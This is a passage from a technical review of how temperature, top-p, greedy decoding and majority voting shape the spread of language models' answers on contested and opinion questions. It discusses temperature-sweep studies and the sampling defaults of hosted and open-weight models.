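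A token that looks unimportant can determine how the rest of an answer goes. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of the responses to a letter puzzle, 43% of those to a general knowledge test and 7% of those to a story-writing task, with about 30 questions per task. In most of the other responses, one outcome stayed highly likely throughout. None of the tasks asked for an opinion, so the rate on contested questions could be higher or lower than any of these.

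Two other studies measured the probability that models give their final answer token after reasoning. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on more than 15,000 questions, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning first. With reasoning, all seven gave their chosen option a higher probability, and the rise was larger when the option was wrong. Better answers can't fully explain the rise, because calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) also worsened for all seven on questions where the model chose the same option both ways. On questions about moral disputes, the closest in the test to contested questions, reasoning did little to improve accuracy but made the models considerably more confident in their wrong answers.

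Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, saw the same pattern in models that handle both images and text. They attribute it to implicit answer conditioning, in which the probability of the answer token mostly reflects consistency with the reasoning once that reasoning has reached a conclusion. In their tests, the share of ten separately sampled answers that agreed with one another still predicted correctness well, even where token probabilities had come to predict it poorly. The mechanism does not require a right answer, so it should also apply to contested questions. A researcher who wants to measure which way a reasoning model leans therefore has to sample the whole response many times, including the reasoning.

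Reasoning can make the confidence a model states in words better calibrated, even if it damages other signals of uncertainty. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. A model can apparently write that it is unsure and still give its final answer token a probability near 1.

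### Majority votes over sampled answers

A system can sample at temperature 1 and still give everyone the same answer if it samples several responses and returns the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this procedure to replace greedy decoding on reasoning problems. It works well there because many lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, and tallying final answers counts them together.

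On a contested question, counting turns a lean into a near-certainty. If each sampled answer says "yes" with a probability of 60%, these are the chances that a majority vote returns "yes":

| Number of sampled answers | Chance that the vote returns "yes" | Temperature with the same effect on a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.53 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.11 |

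*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples a vote needs grows as one over the square of the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. For a 60–40 split, about 150 samples guarantee the leading answer a 95% chance of winning. For a 51–49 split, it takes about 15,000. Unlike greedy decoding, a vote with an ordinary number of samples therefore picks either answer in a near-tie almost equally often.

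*CITE* (2026), a paper on when it is safe to stop sampling, points out that with three or more possible answers, the leading one can be well ahead of each rival and still lack a majority. If a model says "yes" 40% of the time, "no" 30% and "only in local elections" 30%, picking the most common answer from a large sample gives "yes" almost every time, though most of the sampled answers said something else.

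A confident vote certifies only which answer the model gives most often, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains. When that answer is wrong, extra samples make the error more stable, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happens to small models on hard science problems. The same reasoning applies to value questions, even though they have no error to entrench. If a model leans 60–40 toward one answer, a majority of 101 votes will favor that answer about 98% of the time, but the model's own lean is still 60–40.

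Voting and sharpening the stance are closely related. Arzhantsev and colleagues show that their sharpened distribution has an exact interpretation when the power is a whole number K. For a one-word answer, it is equivalent to drawing K independent answers and keeping the batch only if they all agree. With K = 5 and a 60–40 lean toward "yes", 88% of the kept batches are "yes", the same figure as for a single choice at T = 0.2. As the power increases, the distribution concentrates on the answer with the most total support, which is also the answer a vote selects as the number of samples grows without limit.

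A vote can therefore avoid the reversals that greedy decoding produces, as long as it counts stances rather than exact strings. In the wording example, agreement wins if the vote counts "Yes" and "Certainly" together, but "No" wins with 40% if it counts them separately. Arzhantsev and colleagues cite this splitting of support as a reason why voting suits short, standardised answers better than programs or proofs.

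The result of a vote also depends on the sampling temperature. In the two-step tree, disagreement has 65% of the probability at temperature 1, so a vote over many sampled answers returns disagreement. At temperature 0.2, agreement has 54%, so the vote returns agreement.

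## Experiments that change only the temperature

The odds formula predicts how much more often a model should give its favored one-word answer at a lower temperature. To find out what real models do, researchers run temperature sweeps, asking the same model the same questions at several temperatures. Only the temperature differs between runs, so it must be the cause of any difference in the answers that is too large to be sampling noise.

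Some published temperature sweeps find that lowering the temperature pushes answers onto a single option and away from the human distribution, while others find almost no change. Most of this difference comes from what each study measured and how much its models' answers varied to begin with.

### Sweeps that compare whole distributions

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested two forms of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political values. The first was prompted to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives. The second, OpinionGPT, is a set of versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts by such groups. The table gives the average distance from the human answers, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch). It also gives the variance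 of the answers, which is 0.25 when they are split evenly between the two ends of the scale.

| Temperature | Persona prompt: distance | Persona prompt: variance | OpinionGPT: distance | OpinionGPT: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

The persona prompt and OpinionGPT both came closer to the human answers with each increase in temperature, but the changes were modest. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 cut the variance by 13% with the persona prompt and by 7% with OpinionGPT. The odds formula predicts a 7% cut for a 60–40 split between two options and a 49% cut for an 80–20 split, so changes of this size would be expected if the questions with any spread were fairly evenly divided. The averages also pool several personas, and differences between personas need not shrink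 as the temperature falls.

Williams and colleagues describe a stronger effect in words. At the low end of the temperature range, several questions collapsed onto a single answer in both forms of the model, and higher temperatures mostly prevented this. A question can collapse even when the variance barely changes. Suppose a minority answer has a probability of 1% at T = 1. The study drew 500 samples per question in its main experiment, and in that many samples the answer is almost certain to appear at least once. At T = 0.6 its probability falls to 0.05%, and there is a 79% chance that it never appears. The question then counts as collapsed, although the lost answer contributed almost nothing to the variance.

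Raising the temperature made the answers less uniform but also produced many more invalid ones, especially from OpinionGPT. The study used T = 0.9 as a compromise. At that temperature, about 5% of the persona-prompted combinations of question and group still had only one answer, against 1.3% for OpinionGPT. Between 5% and 6% of the persona-prompted answers were invalid, compared with 6% to 14% for OpinionGPT, depending on the group.

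The persona-prompted model's answers varied less than those of real respondents at every temperature tested, including 1.0. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's, yet raising its temperature still brought them closer to people's answers on average, so a model can move closer to human answers without moving closer to human variance. The lowest temperature tested was 0.6, and according to the formula, most of the change for modest leans happens below that.

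In an earlier study, *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) tested temperatures down to almost zero. They noted that previous work on models' opinion distributions had not examined temperature. The "opinions" they tested are judgements about whether a text is abusive, offensive or hate speech, on which human annotators often disagree. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a yes or no on 101 texts from each of three datasets, ten times at each of three temperatures. The last three columns of the table below give the distance between the model's split and the annotators' split, in percentage points.

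| Dataset | Texts on which all annotators agree | T ≈ 0 | T = 0.8 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 26 | 25 | 22 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 8 | 7 | 10 |

Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that sampling at higher temperatures gives distributions closer to the human ones, but the table supports this only weakly. The gain is four points on the dataset where people disagree most, and at T = 2 it becomes a loss on the dataset where they disagree least, presumably because extra randomness can't help much when the annotators are unanimous. The result also depends on the metric. Cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to an answer that people give, was worse at T = 2 than near zero on all three datasets.

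Sampling at a temperature of 2 also flattens the model's distribution rather than reproducing it. The study's log-probability readout is a better guide to that distribution at neutral settings. On MD-Agreement, the readout was 24 points from the annotators, only two points closer than the near-greedy answers. Most of the mismatch was therefore in the model's own probabilities, and neutral sampling would not have removed it.

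Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments using 28 categories, ten times per comment at each temperature. They compared the spread of labels with that of three to five human annotators using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

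| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.573 | 0.559 | 0.554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.592 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.471 | 0.457 | 0.454 |

The divergence fell at every step for every model. Qwen3-8B made most of its improvement between 0 and 0.3, which fits the theory for nearly even splits. A minority option with 45% probability is never chosen under greedy decoding but is chosen 34% of the time at T = 0.3. Even the best result was far from a match. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned on this kind of data, reached 0.299, so training made more difference than any temperature setting.

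The same pattern appears in survey simulation. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature increased the error against human survey answers with all three prompting methods. A temperature of 0.3, which an earlier study had used, did worse than the default. The paper also reports that temperature changes the average answer as well as the spread. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) replicated experiments from operations management with models. The models' decisions clustered on a few options, while people's covered a wide range. Raising the temperature reduced this difference.

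### Sweeps in which little seems to change

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, looked at individual people instead of distributions. They took 39,820 choices between pairs of policy proposals, 20 from each of 1,991 Chilean adults, and had nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families make the same choices at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale.

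Temperature hardly affected how often a model picked the same proposal as the person. Across nine models and three temperatures, agreement ranged from 51.0% to 57.1%, and no model's agreement changed by more than 1.2 percentage points between temperatures. The study also placed the simulated participants on a map according to their choices and measured how far apart they were. The variance in their positions was only 0.4% to 6.2% of the variance among the real participants, with no consistent trend as the temperature rose.

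Country rankings were just as stable in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which asked Llama-3.3-70B to compare 15 countries in pairs on six traits, such as having "better vibes", having more beautiful people and being more democratic. The model wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice, in five settings that included a news article and a Reddit post. Each country gained a point for a win and lost one for a defeat, and the totals ranked the countries for each trait and setting.

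The sweep compared the rankings at T = 1 with those at five lower temperatures. From 0.2 to 0.8, the average rank correlation with T = 1 was at least 0.992, where 1 means an identical order. At T = 0 it was 0.976, and countries moved by about half a place out of 15 on average. The lowest correlation for any one ranking at T = 0 was 0.922. Temperature shifted the choices significantly in 8 of 150 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% threshold. Changing the kind of text the model was writing had a much larger effect, with significant shifts in 22 of 60 comparisons.

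*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) falls in between. Its simulated respondents had nearly the same average scores and standard deviations at all three temperatures tested. Individual respondents' scores changed considerably more between runs, but remained strongly correlated.

### What each measure can detect

These results can be consistent with each other. Suppose a model leans 60–40 towards proposal A, a population splits 55–45 the same way, and the model has no information that would help distinguish A's supporters from its opponents. Greedy decoding then affects some of the studies' outcome measures very differently from others.

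| Outcome measure | Neutral sampling | Greedy decoding | Study using a measure of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of minority answers | 40% | 0% | |
| Variance of the answers | 0.24 | 0 | Williams and colleagues |
| Distance from the population's split | 5 points | 45 points | Pavlovic and Poesio |
| Agreement with individual people | 51% | 55% | Fuentes-Jofre and Candia |
| Which proposal ranks higher | A | A | Trhlik and colleagues |

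The minority answer disappears completely, but agreement with individuals changes by only four points and the ranking doesn't change. Little or no change in agreement or ranking is therefore no evidence that the mix of answers stayed the same.

For agreement, a little algebra shows how much a flat result can hide. If a model's greedy choices match people's choices a fraction a of the time, and a higher temperature flips a fraction f of those choices without regard to what the person chose, the new rate of agreement is:

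a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1)

When a is close to one half, the last term is close to zero for any f. Qwen3-14B's agreement fell from 54.6% at T = 0 to 53.4% at T = 0.7, the drop expected if 13% of its choices had flipped. For a model that starts at 51%, flipping half of all choices would lower agreement by only one point. In a comparison of 32 million simulated survey responses, individual-level accuracy also showed no clear pattern by decoding strategy.

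The Chilean data show that a model can change many of its choices while its rate of agreement with people stays almost the same. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the order of the two proposals at T = 0, Gemma 4-12B changed 22% of its choices, but its agreement with people only fell from 57.1% to 56.8%. That test changed the prompt, not the temperature. For temperature, one can infer from the study's accuracy figures how often each model gave its more common answer letter, A or B, on the 3,982 choices held back for testing.

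| Model | Agreement with people, T = 0 | Agreement, T = 0.7 | Share of the more common letter, T = 0 | Share, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 51.0% | 51.0% | 77.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6% | 53.4% | 60.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 56.7% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 53.7% |

Greedy decoding increased Ministral 3 3B's preference for one letter from 62–38 to 78–22, as a simple account of sharpening would suggest, while its agreement with people did not change. Qwen3-14B instead became much more lopsided at the higher temperature, which is possible because the shares pool answers to thousands of different prompts. In both models, agreement stayed nearly constant even though the answers changed a lot. Gemma 4-31B showed no comparable change in its answers, so temperature may really have made little difference to it.

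The variance in that study also differs from the variance in the World Values Survey test. It measures how much the simulated people differ from one another. Because the study drew only one answer per choice, it cannot show how much repeated answers to one prompt would vary. Random variation in single answers does not give a simulated person a consistent outlook that sets them apart from others. The prompts gave little basis for such an outlook, since 87% of participants shared their age, sex and political position with at least one other participant.

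The country rankings are also insensitive because they record the order of the scores and not the gaps between them. Suppose a model prefers country A to B, A to C and B to C, each time by 60–40. With 100 neutral samples per pair, the countries score 40, 0 and −40. Under greedy decoding they score 200, 0 and −200. The rank correlation is exactly 1, even though greedy decoding has removed every minority choice. So the correlations of 0.976 and above show that temperature seldom changed which countries Llama-3.3-70B favoured overall, but they don't show how strongly it favoured them.

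The study's significance test, a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, compares the choices themselves, but it is designed to detect a shift in a consistent direction across all 105 pairs of countries. Sharpening makes the favourite in each pair more likely to be chosen, and the favourite is sometimes the first country and sometimes the second, so the shifts tend to cancel. Trhlik and colleagues also excluded choices that changed when the two options swapped places, around a fifth of the total, and these probably include many close calls. Their conclusion that context matters more than temperature for the ranking is well supported, but their data are much less informative about whether a lower temperature makes the answers more uniform.

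### Models with little spread to reveal

Temperature sometimes has little effect even when the measure is sensitive enough to detect one. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared full distributions of ratings at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for prompts about Chile, Mexico and the United States, and found minimal practical differences. It attributes this to many prompts producing nearly the same rating at every setting. That implies a very lopsided answer distribution, because raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds. If 95% of answers to a two-way question agree at T = 2, the most common answer must have a probability of about 99.7% at T = 1.

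*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports the same limit in a study of how people and models interpret words like "only". At T = 1, the model gave identical ratings every time in the conditions with "only", while people's ratings varied. The paper notes that repeated sampling can't produce variety when one response already has nearly all the probability. Lowering the temperature would have changed nothing either, because there were no minority ratings to remove.

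In the main experiment of Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged in all five writing settings which of two countries has "better vibes". It chose the same country every time for 81 of the 105 pairs, leaving aside choices that depended on the order of the options. The question has no correct answer, but on most pairs the model had no 60–40 lean for a decoding setting to exaggerate.

The size of the effect therefore depends on how evenly a model divides its probability. Most temperature sweeps use open-weight models, but the emotion-labelling study also included two models hosted by their makers, whose results changed less. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the divergence from human labels fell by 0.021 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.048 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.068 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.093 for Qwen3-8B. The hosted models may have divided their probability less evenly, but they also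 differ from the open ones in size and training, and four models are too few to separate these explanations.

Neither hosted model is among the strongest of late 2026, and labelling emotions is a very different task from discussing politics with a user. A sweep shows that temperature changes the answers, but only for the model and prompts tested. Working out the effect of temperature in a current chat product would require knowing the product's settings and its answers at T = 1. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used only open-weight models so that they could fix each model's exact version and settings, and they exclude hosted systems from the scope of their results.

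## Deployed systems: the settings in use and the uniformity that remains without sharpening

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their leading models on their own servers, so they control which settings outside developers can change. Developers reach the models through an API (application programming interface), which takes a prompt and some settings and returns text. Temperature used to be one of those settings, but by late 2026 all three companies had withdrawn it from most of their leading models. Low temperatures therefore remain in use mainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

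### Hosted models

Anthropic returns an error for any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Opus 5 reasons before it answers by default, and the restriction applies even when the developer turns reasoning off.

Anthropic's Fable models are almost as restricted. On Amazon's cloud service, requests to Claude Fable 5 must keep temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.99 or above, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives much the same rule for the next version. A top-p that high leaves nearly every lean unchanged. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026, and Anthropic is unlikely to have reopened a setting that it closed with Opus 4.7.

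Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to its change log. The API accepts custom values for these two models but ignores them, and Google warned that later generations would return an error instead. The current generation is Gemini 4, and its latest version, Neon, is dated 18 November in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud tells developers who move to any of the four Gemini 4 versions to remove all three settings. Outside developers cannot lower the temperature of a Gemini 4 model, whether the API rejects a custom value or ignores it.

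OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, according to *openai chat completions*, a third-party reference. GPT-6 models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Developers must remove temperature and top-p unless they set reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't change their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies that developers can still lower their temperature by turning off reasoning.

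The same OpenAI rule covers log-probabilities, so a researcher who wants GPT-6 Astra's answer distribution can't read it directly and has to sample whole responses repeatedly.

Google discourages low temperatures because a setting below 1.0 can make Gemini 3 models loop or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning, according to its *Gemini 3 developer guide*. Qwen warns against greedy decoding for similar reasons. Neither company mentions preserving a range of views, so if these recommendations preserve minority answers on contested questions, they do so as a side effect.

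### What a temperature of 1.0 guarantees

An API that ignores a setting without returning an error can mislead researchers. A temperature sweep on Gemini 3.6 Flash will produce a flat line because every run uses Google's own temperature. Researchers might conclude that the model has no minority answers for a low temperature to remove. Claude Sonnet 5 poses the same risk on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter ignores the sampling settings for that model, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A study that reports "temperature 0" for either model may have sampled at 1.0 throughout.

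An application's output can also change without anyone editing its code. In Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash sets the temperature to 0 and fixes the random seed, a common way to request repeatable output. Since 8 October 2026, the Gemini API has sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting. An application that relied on near-greedy decoding through this API now samples at the default temperature, and its users may see minority answers for the first time.

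The default settings are close to neutral sampling. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. When a model chooses between two one-word answers, these settings leave a 60–40 split unchanged, but if one answer has a probability of 95% or more, the model always gives that answer.

A temperature of 1.0 in an API also need not mean T = 1.0 in the softmax formula. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's API multiplied any requested temperature up to 1 by 0.3 and subtracted 0.7 from anything higher, according to the March 2025 model card for DeepSeek-V3-0324 (the developer's page describing the model and how to run it). A request for 1.0 therefore ran at T = 0.3, which turns a 60–40 lean into 79–21. DeepSeek's API documentation recommended 1.3 for general conversation. For this model, that request ran at T = 0.6, which sharpens the probabilities,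 whereas T = 1.3 would even them out.

DeepSeek also disclosed that its website and app ran the model at a temperature of 0.3. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the decoding settings inside their chat products, and their API rules apply only to outside developers. Google Cloud says Gemini 3 models manage their own sampling but doesn't specify what that sampling is. There is no public evidence that low-temperature decoding makes ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app more uniform, but the API rules alone don't rule it out.

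### Where low temperatures survive

People who run an open-weight model choose its settings, and many presumably start from the developer's recommendation. The table shows how some of these recommendations affect a one-word answer when temperature is applied before top-p. Llama models come from Meta, Kimi from Moonshot, Gemma from Google and gpt-oss from OpenAI. The Gemma settings are the defaults listed in *gemma 4 26b a4b*, a page from the hosting company EmpirioLabs, and the others come from the developers' model cards and configuration files.

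| Model | Temperature | Top-p | A 60–40 lean becomes | Two-way leans that become completely uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 66–34 | about 79% and above |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025) | 0.3 | none given | 79–21 | none |
| Qwen3 with reasoning (April 2025) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 66–34 | about 85% and above |
| Qwen3 without reasoning (April 2025) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 64–36 | about 73% and above |
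| Kimi K2 Instruct (July 2025) | 0.6 | none given | 66–34 | none |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60–40 | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 60–40 | 95% and above |
| Gemma 4 26B (April 2026) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 60–40 | 95% and above |

None of these recommendations makes a model with a 60–40 lean state the same stance nearly every time, though Mistral's recommended temperature of 0.15 for Mistral Small 3.2 comes much closer. The usual defaults have a larger effect on leans between about 73% and 95%, where top-p can remove a minority answer that neutral sampling would show to one user in ten or even one in four. These figures describe only a single choice between fixed options, so when a model reasons first, the effect on the complete response could be larger, smaller or reversed.

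Recommended temperatures have also moved towards 1.0. DeepSeek's went from 0.3 to 1.0 within a year, and Moonshot recommended 0.6 for Kimi K2 Instruct but 1.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model it released in November 2025. The older models still matter because downloaded weights can't be withdrawn, and researchers often keep using an old open model so that others can reproduce their results.

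The software that runs a model can matter as much as the recommended settings. vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, reads those settings from a file that comes with the model and samples at temperature 1 if there is no such file. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library uses greedy decoding unless the file or the user turns sampling on. If a model has no recommended settings and leans 60–40 toward one answer, vLLM would return the minority answer 40% of the time, while Transformers would never return it.

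Programs also differ in whether they apply temperature before or after top-p. vLLM applies it before, while llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, applies it after by default. With Qwen3's settings for answering without reasoning, the minority side of a 75–25 lean therefore disappears in vLLM but survives in llama.cpp. Two people could follow the same model card exactly and reach different conclusions about whether the model ever gives the minority answer.

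Applications built for repeatable output are the most likely to use temperatures near zero. DeepSeek's API documentation recommends a temperature of 0.0 for coding and mathematics. *Advanced Model Configuration*, part of the documentation for Google's Gemini CLI command-line tool, describes 0.0 as deterministic and values above 0.7 as creative. According to Bizagi's *Configuring model parameters in an AI Agent*, customers of its business-process automation software can choose between presets named Conservative, Balanced and Creative.

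Labels like these present temperature as a trade-off between reliability and creativity. A developer loses nothing by choosing the reliable end for a tool that extracts invoice numbers. But if the tool also answers staff questions about a disputed workplace policy, the developer has made its stance more uniform, probably without meaning to. The preset works only if the underlying model accepts it, and it would change nothing on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

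### Uniform answers without sharpening

Models can give very uniform answers even when decoding does not sharpen them. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, and compared an Anthropic model's answers with those of people in many countries. On some questions the model assigned a high probability to a single option, while people's answers were much more varied.

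Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned to the options rather than counting its written answers. Greedy decoding therefore can't explain the concentration, which was already in the model's answer distribution for those prompts. The model had gone through post-training on human preferences, which some researchers argue can act like a lower temperature.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found similar uniformity in longer answers. The researchers collected open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as requests for ideas or short creative writing, and sampled 50 responses per request from each model at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses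 to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

Different models also gave similar responses. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the responses compared it to either a river or a weaver.

This is good evidence of repetition at a temperature of 1, but weaker evidence about stances. A top-p of 0.9 still sharpens the output slightly, because it cuts off unlikely tokens at every step of a long answer. Embedding similarity also doesn't measure agreement. Essays for and against votes at 16 share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they could score as very similar, while two essays on the same side could score lower if one was about fairness and the other about turnout. To count stances, a person or another model would have to classify each answer.

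The resemblance between models needs a different explanation from the repetition within each one. If two models both lean 60–40 towards "yes", their answers match 52% of the time under neutral sampling and every time under greedy decoding. If one leans 60–40 towards "yes" and the other 60–40 towards "no", their answers match 48% of the time under neutral sampling and never under greedy decoding. For one-word answers, sharpening therefore amplifies the existing agreement or disagreement between the models' most likely answers. It can't make those answers the same. That has to come from something the models share, such as similar training data.

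Measurements from 2026 suggest that uniformity at or near T = 1 varies widely between models and tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same choice every time on most of the country pairs that Trhlik and colleagues gave it, while the persona-prompted model that Williams and colleagues tested seldom gave only one answer to a survey question. The two studies used very different models and prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause, but it is a reason to measure a model's split rather than assume it is 60–40 or 99–1.

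The prompt can also make answers uniform. Google has removed the temperature setting and advises developers who want more deterministic output to put explicit rules for their use case in a system instruction, a standing text that the model receives with each user's message. Suppose a developer adds "If asked about the voting age, support lowering it to 16." The probability of "yes" might rise from 60% to 99%, and nearly all users would then see "yes" at a temperature of 1. The answers would be almost as consistent as under greedy decoding, but because the instruction changed the answer distribution itself.

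Temperature can't change which answer is most likely in a single choice, but a prompt written for consistency can make "no" the most likely answer just as easily as "yes". The prompt is also a readable record of the stance that someone chose, though users of a chat product usually can't see it.

Reasoning may also make responses uniform. A model that reasons before it answers may reach the same conclusion on nearly every path, so its responses are uniform even at T = 1, where decoding does not sharpen the distribution.

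### Measuring how much decoding adds

If a system samples neutrally, any uniformity in its answers must come from the trained model, the prompt or the reasoning. If it uses a lower temperature or a tight top-p, decoding may add to the uniformity. A researcher can measure how much by sampling two sets of answers from the same model and prompt, one at a temperature of 1 with nothing cut off and the other at the deployed setting. The difference between the two sets is the effect of decoding.

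The example below uses three yes-or-no questions on which a population divides 55–45. On all three, the population's majority stance is also the model's more likely answer. The deployed setting is Llama 3.3's default, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The figures are the percentages of answers that take the minority stance.

| Question | Population | Model at T = 1, no cut-off | Model at deployed setting | Lost before decoding | Lost to decoding |
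|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 34 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 45 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 2 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

Users of the deployed system see the same answer every time on both B and C. Changing the settings would give one user in five a minority answer on B but only one in fifty on C, so fixing the uniformity on C would require a different prompt or different training.

The amount lost before decoding depends on which population the model is compared with. If the comparison were a country that splits 80–20 on question B, the model would have lost nothing before decoding on that question. The amount lost to decoding doesn't depend on the population, because it is measured by comparing the model only with itself.

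The effect of a decoding setting depends on how much probability the model still gives to minority stances, so the same setting can have a large effect on one model and a tiny effect on another that training has already made nearly uniform. The share of uniformity that comes from decoding can therefore be stated only for a given model, prompt and setting, not for language models in general.

Pavlovic and Poesio's results allow a rough version of this comparison with real data. On the dataset where annotators disagreed most, near-greedy decoding added only about two points to GPT-3.5-turbo's average mismatch with people. Larger effects may partly cancel out in that average, because sharpening brings a model closer to people on texts where they nearly all agree and takes it further away where they are divided. Measuring the change in the model's minority share on each text would show whether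 the effects were small or were cancelling out.

This kind of comparison needs many answers. On question A, a researcher would need about 470 answers at each setting for the gap between 40% and 34% to reach two standard errors. On question C, 150 neutral samples give a 95% chance of seeing the minority answer at least once. With fewer samples, C could easily look completely uniform at T = 1, which would hide the small loss caused by decoding.

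For answers longer than one word, the researcher also has to count stances instead of exact strings, and to sample the reasoning along with the answer. The decoding effect can then be negative, as it would be in the example with "No", "Yes" and "Certainly". Such reversals and ordinary sharpening could cancel out in an average over many questions, so it is better to report the change for each question.

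Researchers can run the full comparison on open-weight models, where they control every setting. Among OpenAI's current models, the comparison should also work for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if reasoning is off in both runs. If reasoning were off in the low-temperature run but on in the default run, the difference could come from either the temperature or the reasoning.

For Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, only the provider can vary the temperature. An outside researcher can still measure how uniform the answers are at the fixed setting, and can rule out a developer's choice of temperature as the cause. Comparing the API with the company's chat product would not isolate the effect of decoding, because the product may add its own system instruction, the user's stored preferences or search results, and may use a temperature that the company doesn't disclose.

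## Opinion questionnaires: what an answer at temperature zero measures

A researcher who gives a model a political questionnaire at temperature zero gets one answer per question, the most likely one for that exact prompt. The answer shows which way the model leans but not how strongly, so a model that gives each of its twenty answers a 51% probability gets the same score as one that gives the same answers 99%.

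Greedy answers also make change hard to measure, because they don't show how strongly a model leans. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, imagine a model choosing between Pampers and Huggies diapers before and after Pampers cuts its price. If the probability of Pampers rises from 49% to 51%, the greedy answer switches to Pampers and the model looks very sensitive to price. If it rises from 1% to 49%, the greedy answer is still Huggies and the model looks indifferent to price, although the probability rose 24 times as much. Comparing a model's greedy answers to political questions before and after post-training could likewise exaggerate small changes and miss large ones.

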